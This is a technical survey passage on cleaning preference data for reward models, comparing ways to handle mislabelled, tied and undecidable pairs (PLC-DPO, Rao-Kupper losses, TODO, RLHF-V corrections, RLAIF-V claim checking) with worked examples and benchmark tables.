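A small or negative margin can mean that the label is wrong or that neither answer is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat these cases differently during training, using text-only data. They standardise the margin of each pair as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. Each pair then gets three scores:

- clean: log b_clean + z/τ_dir
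- flipped: log b_flip − z/τ_dir
- tied: log b_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The b values are starting weights, and the τ values control how quickly the scores change with z. A softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary loss ℓ(m), the flipped weight multiplies ℓ(−m), and the tied weight multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the margin is zero.

Suppose all starting weights are equal and both τ values are 1. A pair at z = −2 gets a flipped weight of 0.96, so training almost completely reverses its label. At z = 0 all three weights are one third, so confidence in any correction is zero and the method falls back on ordinary DPO. A pair can therefore count mainly as a tie only if b_tie is larger than the other two starting weights, so the number of detected ties depends partly on a setting chosen in advance.

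Because z is measured from the average margin, a pair can also get a high flipped weight when the model agrees with its label. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5 and a flipped weight of 0.91. Even in a clean dataset, many correctly labeled pairs would have below-average margins. Cho and colleagues limit this effect by using ordinary DPO early in training and capping the strength of the correction later.

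On ordinary text benchmarks, PLC-DPO's answers beat those of standard DPO 60.5% of the time on average, over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. For models trained on a version of UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO won more than half of its comparisons with standard DPO in 19 of 21 combinations, while label smoothing did so in 3. Nobody knows how many UltraFeedback labels are wrong, so the higher win rate does not show that PLC-DPO found the wrong ones. Cho and colleagues also report that it distinguished reversed labels from weak preferences in tests with artificial flips and ties.

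### Relabelling everything with one proprietary model

The developers of Skywork-VL Reward, a 2025 reward model, used a simpler method to clean their data. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o judged every pair in the original open datasets again, including pairs whose labels a reward model would have accepted, and the developers filtered out the low-quality pairs.

Zhang and colleagues object that this costs too much for large datasets and limits the reward model to the ability of GPT-4o. Whether their own method costs less depends on how many pairs are in dispute. With three annotating models, for example, its third step needs six verdicts per disputed pair, so it takes fewer verdicts than judging every pair once with GPT-4o only if fewer than one pair in six reaches that step. Smaller models could still make each verdict cheaper.

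The results in the Skywork-VL Reward paper suggest that an annotator's accuracy does not strictly limit the accuracy of a reward model trained on its labels. Skywork-VL Reward scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, 74.4% on Multimodal RewardBench and 65.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, while its annotator, GPT-4o, scored 65.8%, 70.8% and 58.2%. A reward model can outperform its annotator because scattered labeling errors partly cancel over many pairs. Errors that the annotator repeats do not cancel, so they may still limit the reward model.

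DT2IT-MRM scored higher than Skywork-VL Reward on all three benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of curation because the prompts and answers in their training data also differ. A fair test would be to relabel the same five datasets with GPT-4o and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

### When a model curates its own data

A reward model used to decide which labels to trust may keep the wrong labels it agrees with. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the model orders 80% of pairs correctly, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. Model and label are then both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. All of these pairs are accepted because model and label agree, so about 6% of the accepted labels are wrong. New annotators relabel the other 32% of pairs. If they are right 85% of the time, about 9% of all labels are wrong at the end.

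Now suppose the model has learned from data with the same biases, and errs on half of the wrongly labelled pairs while still being right on 80% of all pairs. Wrong labels on 10% of all pairs then pass the check, and 20% of pairs go to the new annotators, leaving 13% of labels wrong. Better annotators could lower this only to 10%, because they never see the pairs that the model and the original labels both get wrong.

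Li and colleagues tested this weakness by reversing the labels that RIME's reward model would then be least likely to flag as wrong. Returns were lower than with random flips in 19 of 24 settings. On HalfCheetah at a 40% flip rate, the return was 26, compared with 309 under random flips. But on Walker, returns were higher than under random flips at all four rates.

SURF, one of the algorithms without a denoising step, adds training labels predicted by its own reward model. It often had the lowest returns of the four algorithms, and Li and colleagues suspect that it amplified its own errors. But SURF was already well behind on HalfCheetah with 10% of labels flipped at random, and the study has no results without flips, so SURF may just suit that task less well.

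DT2IT-MRM has some protection against its reward model's errors. The first reward model was trained on new data that GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers. It then checked datasets labelled by other annotators, so its errors may differ from theirs. When the reward model disagrees with a label, the several vision-language models in the third step can also overrule the reward model. Accuracy rose slightly from the first round to the second.

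The protection is weaker when the new model checks the whole collection, because it has just trained on those labels and will tend to reproduce them, including some that are wrong. Training for a single pass over the data limits memorisation, but the model can still learn a bias that many labels share. The voting models in the first step would have the same problem if they had trained on the datasets under review.

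Independent relabelling of disputed pairs therefore answers only part of the objection. Developers could check the accepted labels too, by sending a random sample of those pairs to the same annotators or to people. In the example above, about 6% of the accepted labels would be wrong if the errors were unrelated, and 12.5% if the model shared half of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a check.

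People would be the better choice for correcting human-labelled data such as MM-RLHF. If a human label reflects a minority view of how much detail an answer needs, the reward models may vote against it and other models may then replace it, as they would a miscount. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the curated data scored six pairs lower out of 170 than the uncurated data. This difference is too small to show that curation overwrote human preferences, but it is what we would expect if it had.

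## Tied pairs: dropping them, training on them and scoring them

Reversing the label fixes a mislabeled pair but not a tied one, which has no correct winner. Developers can drop the tied pair, edit one of its answers until there is a winner, give the pair less weight, or keep it and train the reward model to score both answers equally. In testing, a tie can count as an error, earn half a point or be left out of the score.

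### Dropping ties and near-ties

The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner for each pair, so keeping a tied pair means labeling one response as better when neither is. Dropping tied pairs avoids the variance and learned biases that such labels cause, and it shortens training.

Each label on a near-tie also provides little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time when its reward is 2 points higher, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2 points higher. Finding out which answer is better takes more than 50 times as many labels in the second case. A developer with the budget for only one label per pair may do better to label pairs whose answers clearly differ.

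Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this while developing BaseReward. They trained a separate reward model on each of several datasets, always starting from the same vision-language model. Two of the datasets come from UltraFeedback, a text-only collection that GPT-4 scored. Ultra-All has about 300,000 pairs, and Ultra-Hard, despite its name, keeps only the 63,000 with the widest score gaps.

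| Test | Ultra-All | Ultra-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.1% | 68.4% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, ACC | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, ACC+ | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Multimodal average, as reported | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| RewardBench (text only) | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| RM-Bench (text only) | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The final model uses only Ultra-Hard because training on it takes less compute. The paper reports almost equal multimodal averages for Ultra-All and Ultra-Hard, but these do not match the means of the three individual accuracies, which are 70.2% for Ultra-All and 68.9% for Ultra-Hard. Another table in the paper also gives Ultra-Hard's accuracy on VL-RewardBench as 59.8%.

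Ultra-All scores the same or higher on every multimodal test and lower on both text tests. The ACC+ gap is probably a single prompt. The gap on Multimodal RewardBench is harder to dismiss, though part of it may come from the safety and bias questions, where scores vary widely. Ultra-Hard scored 60.2% on those questions, while three other text datasets scored between 82.5% and 94.7%.

A fifth of the pairs produced most of the improvement, which is a good reason to drop near-ties when training time is short but weaker evidence that near-ties do harm. According to Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, or roughly 384,000 possible pairs. Removing the 17% with equal scores would leave close to 320,000, so Ultra-All probably already excluded exact ties. Ultra-Hard's size suggests one pair per prompt. Much of the saving may therefore come from removing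 repeated comparisons on the same prompt, and the experiment did not include a random subset of 63,000 pairs to test this.

Both datasets are also text only. When the prompt includes an image, two answers can be nearly identical and one can still be clearly better. For example, two descriptions of a photograph might match word for word except that one counts three bicycles outside the shop and the other counts four. A judge of overall quality might score them almost equally, even though the photograph shows which count is right.

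Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, tested nine reward models for generated video on pairs with small, known differences. They changed one property of a generated video, such as the order of its segments, so that the original is better by construction. One change reduces the number of denoising steps, the passes in which the generator refines the video, from 50 to 8 or 16. Eight of the nine models were less accurate on the 16-step pairs than on the 8-step pairs, by 7.4 to 14.2 points. People agreed with the constructed label on only 84% of a sample of the 8-step pairs, so some of the 16-step pairs may look tied to them too. Even so, filtering out pairs with small differences would remove many that have a known winner and that reward models still get wrong.

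### Editing tied pairs or giving them less weight

In MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues had annotators turn ties into ordinary preference pairs. When several answers were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one as the chosen answer. This would give the two captions with the invented cat an accurate caption to be compared against. When several answers were equally good, annotators inserted deliberate errors to create a rejected answer.

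However, edited answers can bring back shortcuts like those in POVID, because a reward model can learn to recognise human-written text. When both answers are good, editing also discards the useful information that they deserve the same score.

Dynamic Reward Scaling, a milder option in the same paper, keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Zhang and colleagues first train a reward model on the human rankings and use it to compute each pair's margin. Pairs with larger margins then get more weight in DPO, so near-ties contribute less. In the earlier example, ties made up 20% of the pairs and supplied about half of the summed gradient magnitude. Halving their weight would reduce their share of the gradient magnitude to about a third.

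The weights are only as reliable as the reward model that computes them. Suppose the model has learned to score longer answers higher, and a tied pair contains a long and a short answer. The margin is positive if the label favours the long answer and negative if it favours the short one, so the pair gets more weight in the first case and less in the second. Weighting would then strengthen the model's length bias.

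Zhang and colleagues apply these weights to the answering model, not the reward model. They report a 19.5% gain in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety for one seven-billion-parameter model, but these figures reflect the combined effect of the weighting and the new dataset, not the weighting alone.

### The Rao-Kupper model

Dropping every tie leaves the reward model without examples of answers that should score the same. The remaining data does not directly stop the model from scoring the two captions of the sleeping dog differently. Reinforcement learning can magnify even a small difference in scores, as it does with contested pairs. Training on pairs labeled as ties gives the model direct evidence that some differences, such as word order, do not matter.

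Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. In their model, an annotator perceives the difference in reward with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, ln θ. Write d for r(x, A) − r(x, B). The three outcomes then have the probabilities

P(A wins) = σ(d − ln θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − ln θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

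The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For θ = 2, the rounded probabilities are as follows.

| Reward difference d | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third at θ = 2 and two thirds at θ = 5. Ties are less likely when the rewards differ, so θ must be at least (1 + t)/(1 − t) to match a dataset in which a share t of the pairs are ties. The minimum is 1.8 for WildVision, where voters named no winner in 28.5% of votes.

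The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. The tie probability is a constant times the product of the two win probabilities, so the loss on a tie is the loss for "A wins" plus the loss for "B wins", apart from a constant. With θ fixed, one tie label has the same effect as two opposite labels on the same pair.

The next table shows how strongly training on each label widens a margin m when θ = 2. A negative value means that training pulls the two scores together.

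| Margin m | Win, Bradley-Terry loss | Win, Rao-Kupper loss | Tie, Rao-Kupper loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.72 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

When two equally good answers already have equal scores, training on a tie label doesn't change the scores. Training on a winner picked by coin toss would push them apart with a strength of 0.5 in a random direction, which is how chance bonuses like the one for mentioning the weather arise.

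Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, but the developer trains with the Bradley-Terry loss. The learned margin then depends on whether the developer drops the ties or keeps them.

| True reward difference | Learned margin, ties dropped | Learned margin, ties settled by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 1.83 |

Dropping ties exaggerates every difference between answers, because it removes the votes that showed they were close. Breaking ties by coin toss understates the differences. Neither changes the order of the answers, so best-of-N sampling would pick the same one. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the margins, and exaggerated margins have much the same effect as a weaker penalty β.

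With the right θ and enough data, the Rao-Kupper loss recovers the true differences, but it assumes that all annotators have the same threshold on all prompts. Liu and colleagues had two language models look for ties in HH-RLHF, a text dataset with over 160,000 pairs. The models evidently had very different thresholds, since one found 847 ties and the other found 3,553.

### What training on ties has achieved in text models

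Liu and colleagues first compared the two losses in a simulation with a known reward function. The Rao-Kupper loss estimated reward differences more accurately, but it reduced the average error by only 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These reductions are far smaller than the greatest possible shortfalls from deciding ties by coin toss, which are 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62 at the same settings.

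Most existing datasets do not record ties. For these, Liu and colleagues assume a value of θ, calculate how much breaking ties by coin toss would have shrunk each margin, and adjust the loss accordingly. On HH-RLHF, with a language model of 160 million parameters, accuracy rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the adjustment at θ = 5. This gain is hard to attribute to better-measured margins, because accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, which breaking ties by coin toss does not change. The adjusted loss may instead have trained a very small model more effectively.

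The same adjustment gave a modest gain in a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters. Answers from the adjusted model beat those from ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues mixed clear pairs with the ties that the two language models had found, in different proportions, and compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the Rao-Kupper loss. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won well over half of its comparisons when all the training pairs were ties.

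DPO's starting point explains that final result. The answering model normally starts equal to its reference model, so every margin is zero. The tie loss has zero gradient there, so training only on ties leaves the model unchanged. The comparison was therefore between the starting model and one trained on arbitrarily chosen winners. This is good evidence that forced labels on ties do harm, but it supports dropping ties just as well as training on them.

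Guo and colleagues' TODO objective uses the same formulas inside DPO, with α = ln θ. For a clear pair, the loss is −log σ(m − α), so the recorded winner's probability is above one half only when the margin m exceeds α. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with and without ties, and on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy on test pairs that have a winner.

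| Training data | Share of ties | DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | TODO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 76.4% | 77.2% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 77.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 17% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

When the data contain ties, TODO does better than DPO in every case. Training on ties instead of leaving them out gives mixed results. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell slightly when ties replaced a fifth of the clear pairs, though the standard error on 1,500 test pairs is about 1.1 points. On Chatbot Arena, ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points at α = 0.1 and by 0.3 at α = 0.5, but lowered it by 0.9 at α = 0.8. The human tie votes in Chatbot Arena may be better evidence that two answers are equal than the matching GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback.

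The best value of θ also seems to be a poor guide to how often annotators call ties. At α = 0.1, θ is 1.11, which allows ties on at most 5% of pairs, although 17% of the Chatbot Arena training pairs were ties. Liu and colleagues' choice of θ = 5 implies ties on two thirds of pairs whose answers have equal rewards, yet even the labeller that called more ties did so on only 2.2% of HH-RLHF. Under the model, these two rates are compatible only if the answers in a typical pair differ by more than 5 points in reward. In practice, θ seems to be a training setting that developers tune for performance.

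Guo and colleagues also report average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these vary too much to show whether DPO or TODO is better. Adding 10% ties to DPO's training data, each with an arbitrary winner, raised Mistral's average from 66.2% to 70.6%. The theory doesn't predict this gain, which is larger than most of the differences between DPO and TODO.

Both studies trained answering models. Guo and colleagues suggest training a reward model with the same three outcomes, but leave that to future work.

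### Ties in multimodal training

A generative judge can learn about ties without a new loss, because "tie" is just another verdict it can write. *LLaVA-Critic* describes a judge trained this way on 40,100 pairs. The 5,000 VLFeedback ties mentioned earlier make up about 12% of them. Another 20,000 pairs from VLFeedback have average scores more than 0.6 apart, and the remaining 15,100 come from two datasets with human preferences or corrections. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each verdict.

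This combines two of the policies by keeping exact ties as ties and dropping the VLFeedback pairs with small gaps, where a winner would be least reliable. The judge is trained on clear ties and clear wins, but on fewer pairs near the boundary between them.

Training improved agreement with human votes on 2,000 WildVision pairs. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.6% when ties counted and from 64.0% to 72.2% when they did not. The gain was larger without ties, so the tie examples may not account for most of the improvement. The training set also contained over 70,000 ratings of single answers, and these comparisons do not separate their effect from that of the ties.

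Li and colleagues trained a scalar reward model for generated video with a tie-aware Bradley-Terry loss, following the design of VideoReward, an earlier model trained on human preferences. Their 160,000 training pairs all have a winner by construction, so the experiment tests training on data without ties. Starting from the same base model, the new reward model beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on the VBench-2.0 benchmark but trailed it by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three others. Pairs with a constructed winner can thus replace many human labels, including ties, but they did not fully match human labels on most of these benchmarks.

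### How scoring rules change rankings

A test set may contain pairs that people labeled as ties, and a judge may also predict ties. Which judge scores higher can then depend on the scoring rule.

Two judges can be equally accurate on the pairs where both people and the judge picked a winner, but differ in accuracy over all pairs. Suppose 28.5% of the test pairs are human ties, as in WildVision. Judge A never predicts a tie and picks the right winner on 73% of the other pairs, so its accuracy over all pairs is 52%. Judge B predicts a tie on 60% of the human ties and, wrongly, on 20% of the other pairs. On the non-tied pairs where it picks a winner, it is also right 73% of the time, but its accuracy over all pairs is 59%.

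The *LLaVA-Critic* results include real examples. They come from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark in which people compared answers about images.

| Judge | Accuracy, ties counted | Accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.8% | 64.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 51.3% | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 55.6% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 57.8% | 71.5% |

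Qwen2-VL-7B is 7.8 points behind LLaVA-OneVision-7B when ties count and 9.5 points ahead when they do not. LLaVA-Critic-7B leads the much larger LLaVA-OneVision-72B only when ties count. The first column is more relevant to a developer who needs a judge to filter out tied pairs, and the second to one who only wants to find the better of two clearly different answers.

Every pair in *IsoVRBench* has a winner, so ties come only from the reward models' judgments. Li and colleagues count these ties as errors in their main results and exclude them in a second table. The last column below gives each tie half a point, the average score from guessing at random. It is calculated from the tie rates and the column that counts ties as errors.

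| Reward model | Pairs tied | Ties count as errors | Ties left out | Half a point per tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 69.1% |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
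| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.7% | 50.0% |

VisionReward ranks seventh when its ties count as errors, second when they are excluded, and sixth when each counts as half a point. PickScore falls from second to fifth when ties are excluded, although its own score does not change.

Leaving ties out inflates VisionReward's accuracy because the model ties most often on pairs that are hard for it. Its two accuracies imply that it tied on about 42% of the pairs with shuffled segments but on only 3% of those where a smaller generator made the worse video. On the shuffled pairs it decided, it was right 47.4% of the time, slightly below chance. Giving half a point per tie scores a model that abstains the same as one that guesses. This is probably the fairest rule for best-of-N sampling, where someone has to pick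 an answer anyway.

Many of these ties occur because the scale is too coarse to show which video the model rates higher. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores and almost never tied. LiFT produced only ten and gave 40% of the clips the same score, 0.9. Ties are also common when a general vision-language model is asked for a single digit, and Qwen3-VL-8B tied on about half of a sample of pairs. Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each.

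A scalar reward model with fine scores has the opposite problem on real ties, because it nearly always puts one answer slightly ahead. It needs a rule for when a margin is small enough to count as a tie. Choosing the most likely outcome under the Rao-Kupper model does not work when θ is below 2, because one of the two wins is then always at least as likely as a tie, even when the rewards are equal. With TODO's usual setting of α = 0.5, or θ = 1.65, this rule would never predict a tie. Developers can instead set a cut-off for the margin, but they should choose it on separate data, since fitting it to the test set would inflate the score.

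### When each choice is justified

Dropping exact ties is reasonable when clear pairs are plentiful and the reward model only has to rank answers. It preserves the order of the answers and keeps arbitrary winners out of the data. It is also safer when the tie labels are unreliable. Dropping a pair that was wrongly labeled a tie loses one label, but training on it as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference. At a margin of 2 with θ = 2, it takes more than three correct win labels to offset one false tie. False ties are a serious risk with AI annotators, since GPT-4V agreed poorly with people about ties in WildVision.

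Training on ties makes more sense when annotators could vote for a tie and the reward will guide reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margins matters, and the answers all come from one model, so many comparisons will be close. So far, the support for training on ties is more mathematical than experimental. The two text-only studies show that a tie-aware loss beats treating ties as wins but has no consistent advantage over dropping ties, and neither study trained a vision-language reward model.

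How to handle a near-tie depends more on why the gap is small than on how small it is. If two AI ratings differ by a tenth of a point, the order may be noise, and dropping the pair or reducing its weight loses little information. If one answer miscounts the bicycles, the pair should be kept with its preference label. If both answers are bad, the pair needs a third, correct answer for comparison.

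## Undecidable pairs: giving annotators more to go on

If an annotator labels the undecidable pair about the blurred street sign by tossing a coin, the chance of a label for Mill Road is one half, whether the sign says Mill Road or Hill Road. Any set of such labels is equally likely in both cases, so no loss function can recover the right answer from them. The robust loss is undefined for these labels because its formula divides by 1 − 2ε, which is zero at the coin toss's flip rate of ε = 0.5.

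The reward model may still learn to read signs from other pairs where the signs are legible, but the judgement missing for this pair has to come from someone who is shown more, knows more or is asked an easier question.

Changing the loss has had modest results even on text data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared text-only reward models derived from one 27-billion-parameter model. Every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models, and they did not examine undecidable pairs separately.

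### A separate "cannot judge" answer

If annotators can say that they cannot judge a pair, their guesses stay out of the data. In the earlier example, laypeople guess on 80% of chest X-ray pairs, which gives a flip rate of 0.4, so training needs about 25 times as many labels as with clean data. If they abstain on those pairs instead, they label one pair in five, all correctly, and need to look at only five times as many pairs as with clean data. In general, guessing on a share u of pairs multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − u)², while abstaining on them multiplies it by 1/(1 − u).

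"Cannot judge" has to be separate from "tie" because a tie means that the answers are about equally good. If the name on the sign is in fact Mill Road, recording the pair as a tie trains the reward model to ignore a difference it might have learned to detect. Developers can also send pairs marked "cannot judge" to a better-informed annotator, which would waste money on real ties.

The annotation form for Multimodal RewardBench makes this separation. Yasunaga and colleagues asked whether each answer contained major errors, and annotators could reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Later in the form, they asked which answer was better, and annotators could choose neither. The paper does not report how often annotators chose "I don't know".

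*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025), the successor to *Multimodal RewardBench*, tests judges of generated images, edited images, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. Its annotation form combines uncertainty with near-equality in the middle options, "Unsure or A is negligibly better" and "Unsure or B is negligibly better". An annotator who has checked two images and found them nearly equal therefore has the same two options as one who has no idea which is better, and both have to lean toward A or B.

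### Better images, experts and reference answers

Developers can screen out poor images before annotation, but how much a blur matters depends on the question. A blurry photograph may have an unreadable sign but still show clearly that the bus beneath it is green. A filter based only on image quality would discard a usable question about the bus's color, so developers should check the image and question together.

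The reward model also needs the visual detail the annotators used. If annotators zoom in to read a sign, and the photograph is then shrunk for training until the sign is illegible, the model can't connect the correct label to the text on the sign.

Some images are sharp but take specialist knowledge to interpret. VL-RewardBench excluded questions that required expertise beyond graduate level, whereas Yasunaga and colleagues paid 250 dollars an hour for experts in mathematics and in each of the 30 college subjects covered by their knowledge questions. If a pair took eight minutes, about the minimum average for long image answers in MM-RLHF, having three experts judge it would cost 100 dollars. That is affordable for a benchmark of a few thousand pairs but not for a training set the size of VLFeedback.

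A reference answer can supply the missing fact with less effort, and AI annotators can use one too, as GPT-5.2 did for DT2IT-MRM. But a known final answer does not show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. For knowledge and mathematics questions, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten solutions per question from one model and paired one that reached the known answer with one that did not. They dropped 20% of the questions because the ten solutions were all right or all wrong. Three experts then read each solution with the right final answer, and the example was kept only if at least two of them accepted the reasoning. This removed 40% of the remaining examples, leaving about 48% of the original questions.

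The 40% figure gives a rough idea of how many flawed solutions a dataset like MMPR may keep as chosen answers. It comes from models available in December 2024, some of them small, so the share may be lower for newer models.

### Correcting the faulty parts of an answer

Some pairs are hard to judge only because the answers are long. One description may get the people right and the furniture wrong, while the other does the reverse. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that annotators often cannot agree on how to rank such pairs. The model could not learn what a correct answer looks like even from a clear ranking.

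They therefore asked annotators to correct answers instead of comparing them. In about 1,400 answers by Muffin, a vision-language model, the annotators rewrote only the segments that did not match the image. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 segments rewritten. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

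Training used a variant of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

(1/N) [ Σ_unchanged log p + γ Σ_corrected log p ]

where p is the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. In an answer of 60 tokens with 6 corrected, the corrected ones supply 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

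On a test of 146 items checked by people, the share of answers with any invented or wrong content fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only object errors, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The model had also trained on human-answered visual questions, which alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. That training did not reduce object errors, so the corrections probably caused that drop. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave 57.5%, a difference of three answers.

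Yu and colleagues also trained their model on ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrected answers gave about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. The two datasets also had different prompts and answers, so the corrections may not fully explain why fewer examples were enough.

Corrections leave most words unchanged, so the two answers should differ little in style. However, the text-only reward model described earlier still ordered most RLHF-V pairs correctly, so some difference remains.

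Corrections help most when each fact is easy to check but the answers as a whole are hard to compare. An annotator who can't read the street sign can't correct the street name, but they could replace it with a statement that the sign is illegible, which would keep the rest of the answer usable.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

About half a year later, part of the same team replaced the human corrector with a model that checks one claim at a time. The method of Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, has four steps:

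1. The answering model writes several answers to the same prompt, so that they share a style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. An open vision-language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and gives a probability for each reply.
4. Each answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes". The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one, and answers with equal scores form no pair.

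Yu and colleagues compared these labels with others by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data. The table shows how often people agreed with the labels and how often the trained model's image descriptions mentioned objects that were not there. Before training, the second figure was 54.5%.

| Source of labels | Agreement with people | Descriptions with invented objects |
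|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, 34-billion-parameter annotator | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim by claim, 12-billion-parameter annotator | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| VLFeedback, labelled by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Whole answers, 34-billion-parameter annotator | 66.7% | 53.1% |

The same annotator thus gave much better labels when it judged single claims. The agreement measure is lenient because it counts a pair as agreement whenever people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one. If 30% of the pairs were ties, random labels would score 65%, so the whole-answer labels may have been little better than chance. For VLFeedback, the remaining 7.7% is a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels in the sample.

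Agreement with people does not fully explain the results, since the smaller annotator's labels matched people's judgments less often than VLFeedback's did, yet led to fewer invented objects. The source of the answers probably also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the model-written chosen answers with human-corrected ones from RLHF-V in another experiment, the share of descriptions with invented objects rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect that human wording gives the model superficial patterns to learn.

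After four rounds of this training, the share of answers with invented or wrong content on the same 146-item human test fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. For a 12-billion-parameter model that labelled its own answers, it fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. Yu and colleagues also used these answering models as scorers. They chose the best of 32 answers from the smaller model, using the DPO log-probability ratio divided by answer length as the reward, and this lowered its rate from 44.5% to 39.7%.

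The scoring rule has no "cannot judge" option. A claim about the blurred sign counts as false whether the annotator puts the probability of "no" at 51% or 99%. A simple remedy would be to ignore claims for which "yes" and "no" are nearly equally probable. The score also counts only false claims, so an answer that omits something important is not penalized for the omission.

Other projects have since used both approaches. *VL-RewardBench* and DT2IT-MRM drew on RLAIF-V's pairs. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) includes a test for reward models that pairs wrong AI answers about several images with versions that people corrected.

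### Correctness first, preference second

Open-ended prompts in Multimodal RewardBench, such as requests for a detailed caption, had no reference answer. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better, and Yasunaga and colleagues decided each question by majority vote. They dropped a pair if the three comparisons all differed or if most annotators saw a tie. If only one answer was correct, the pair tested correctness. If both were correct or both incorrect, the pair tested preference, with the better answer as the chosen one. The separate correctness judgments make it possible to tell whether a preferred answer was correct or only the better of two incorrect answers.

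In pilot rounds, annotators flagged details they could not verify from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major, objective errors and serious omissions. Unanimous agreement on correctness then rose from 61% to 75%. When three annotators split on a yes-or-no vote, one of the three pairs still agrees, so these figures imply that pairwise agreement rose from 74% to 83%. For comparisons, "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%, though it is unclear whether it counted as disagreement when one annotator chose a tie and another chose a winner.

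The new instructions told annotators to stop counting the liquid's identity, but did not help them identify it. This raises agreement but leaves the reward model without a signal against confident claims that the image does not support. Annotators could have answered if they had been asked whether the image shows that the liquid is oil.

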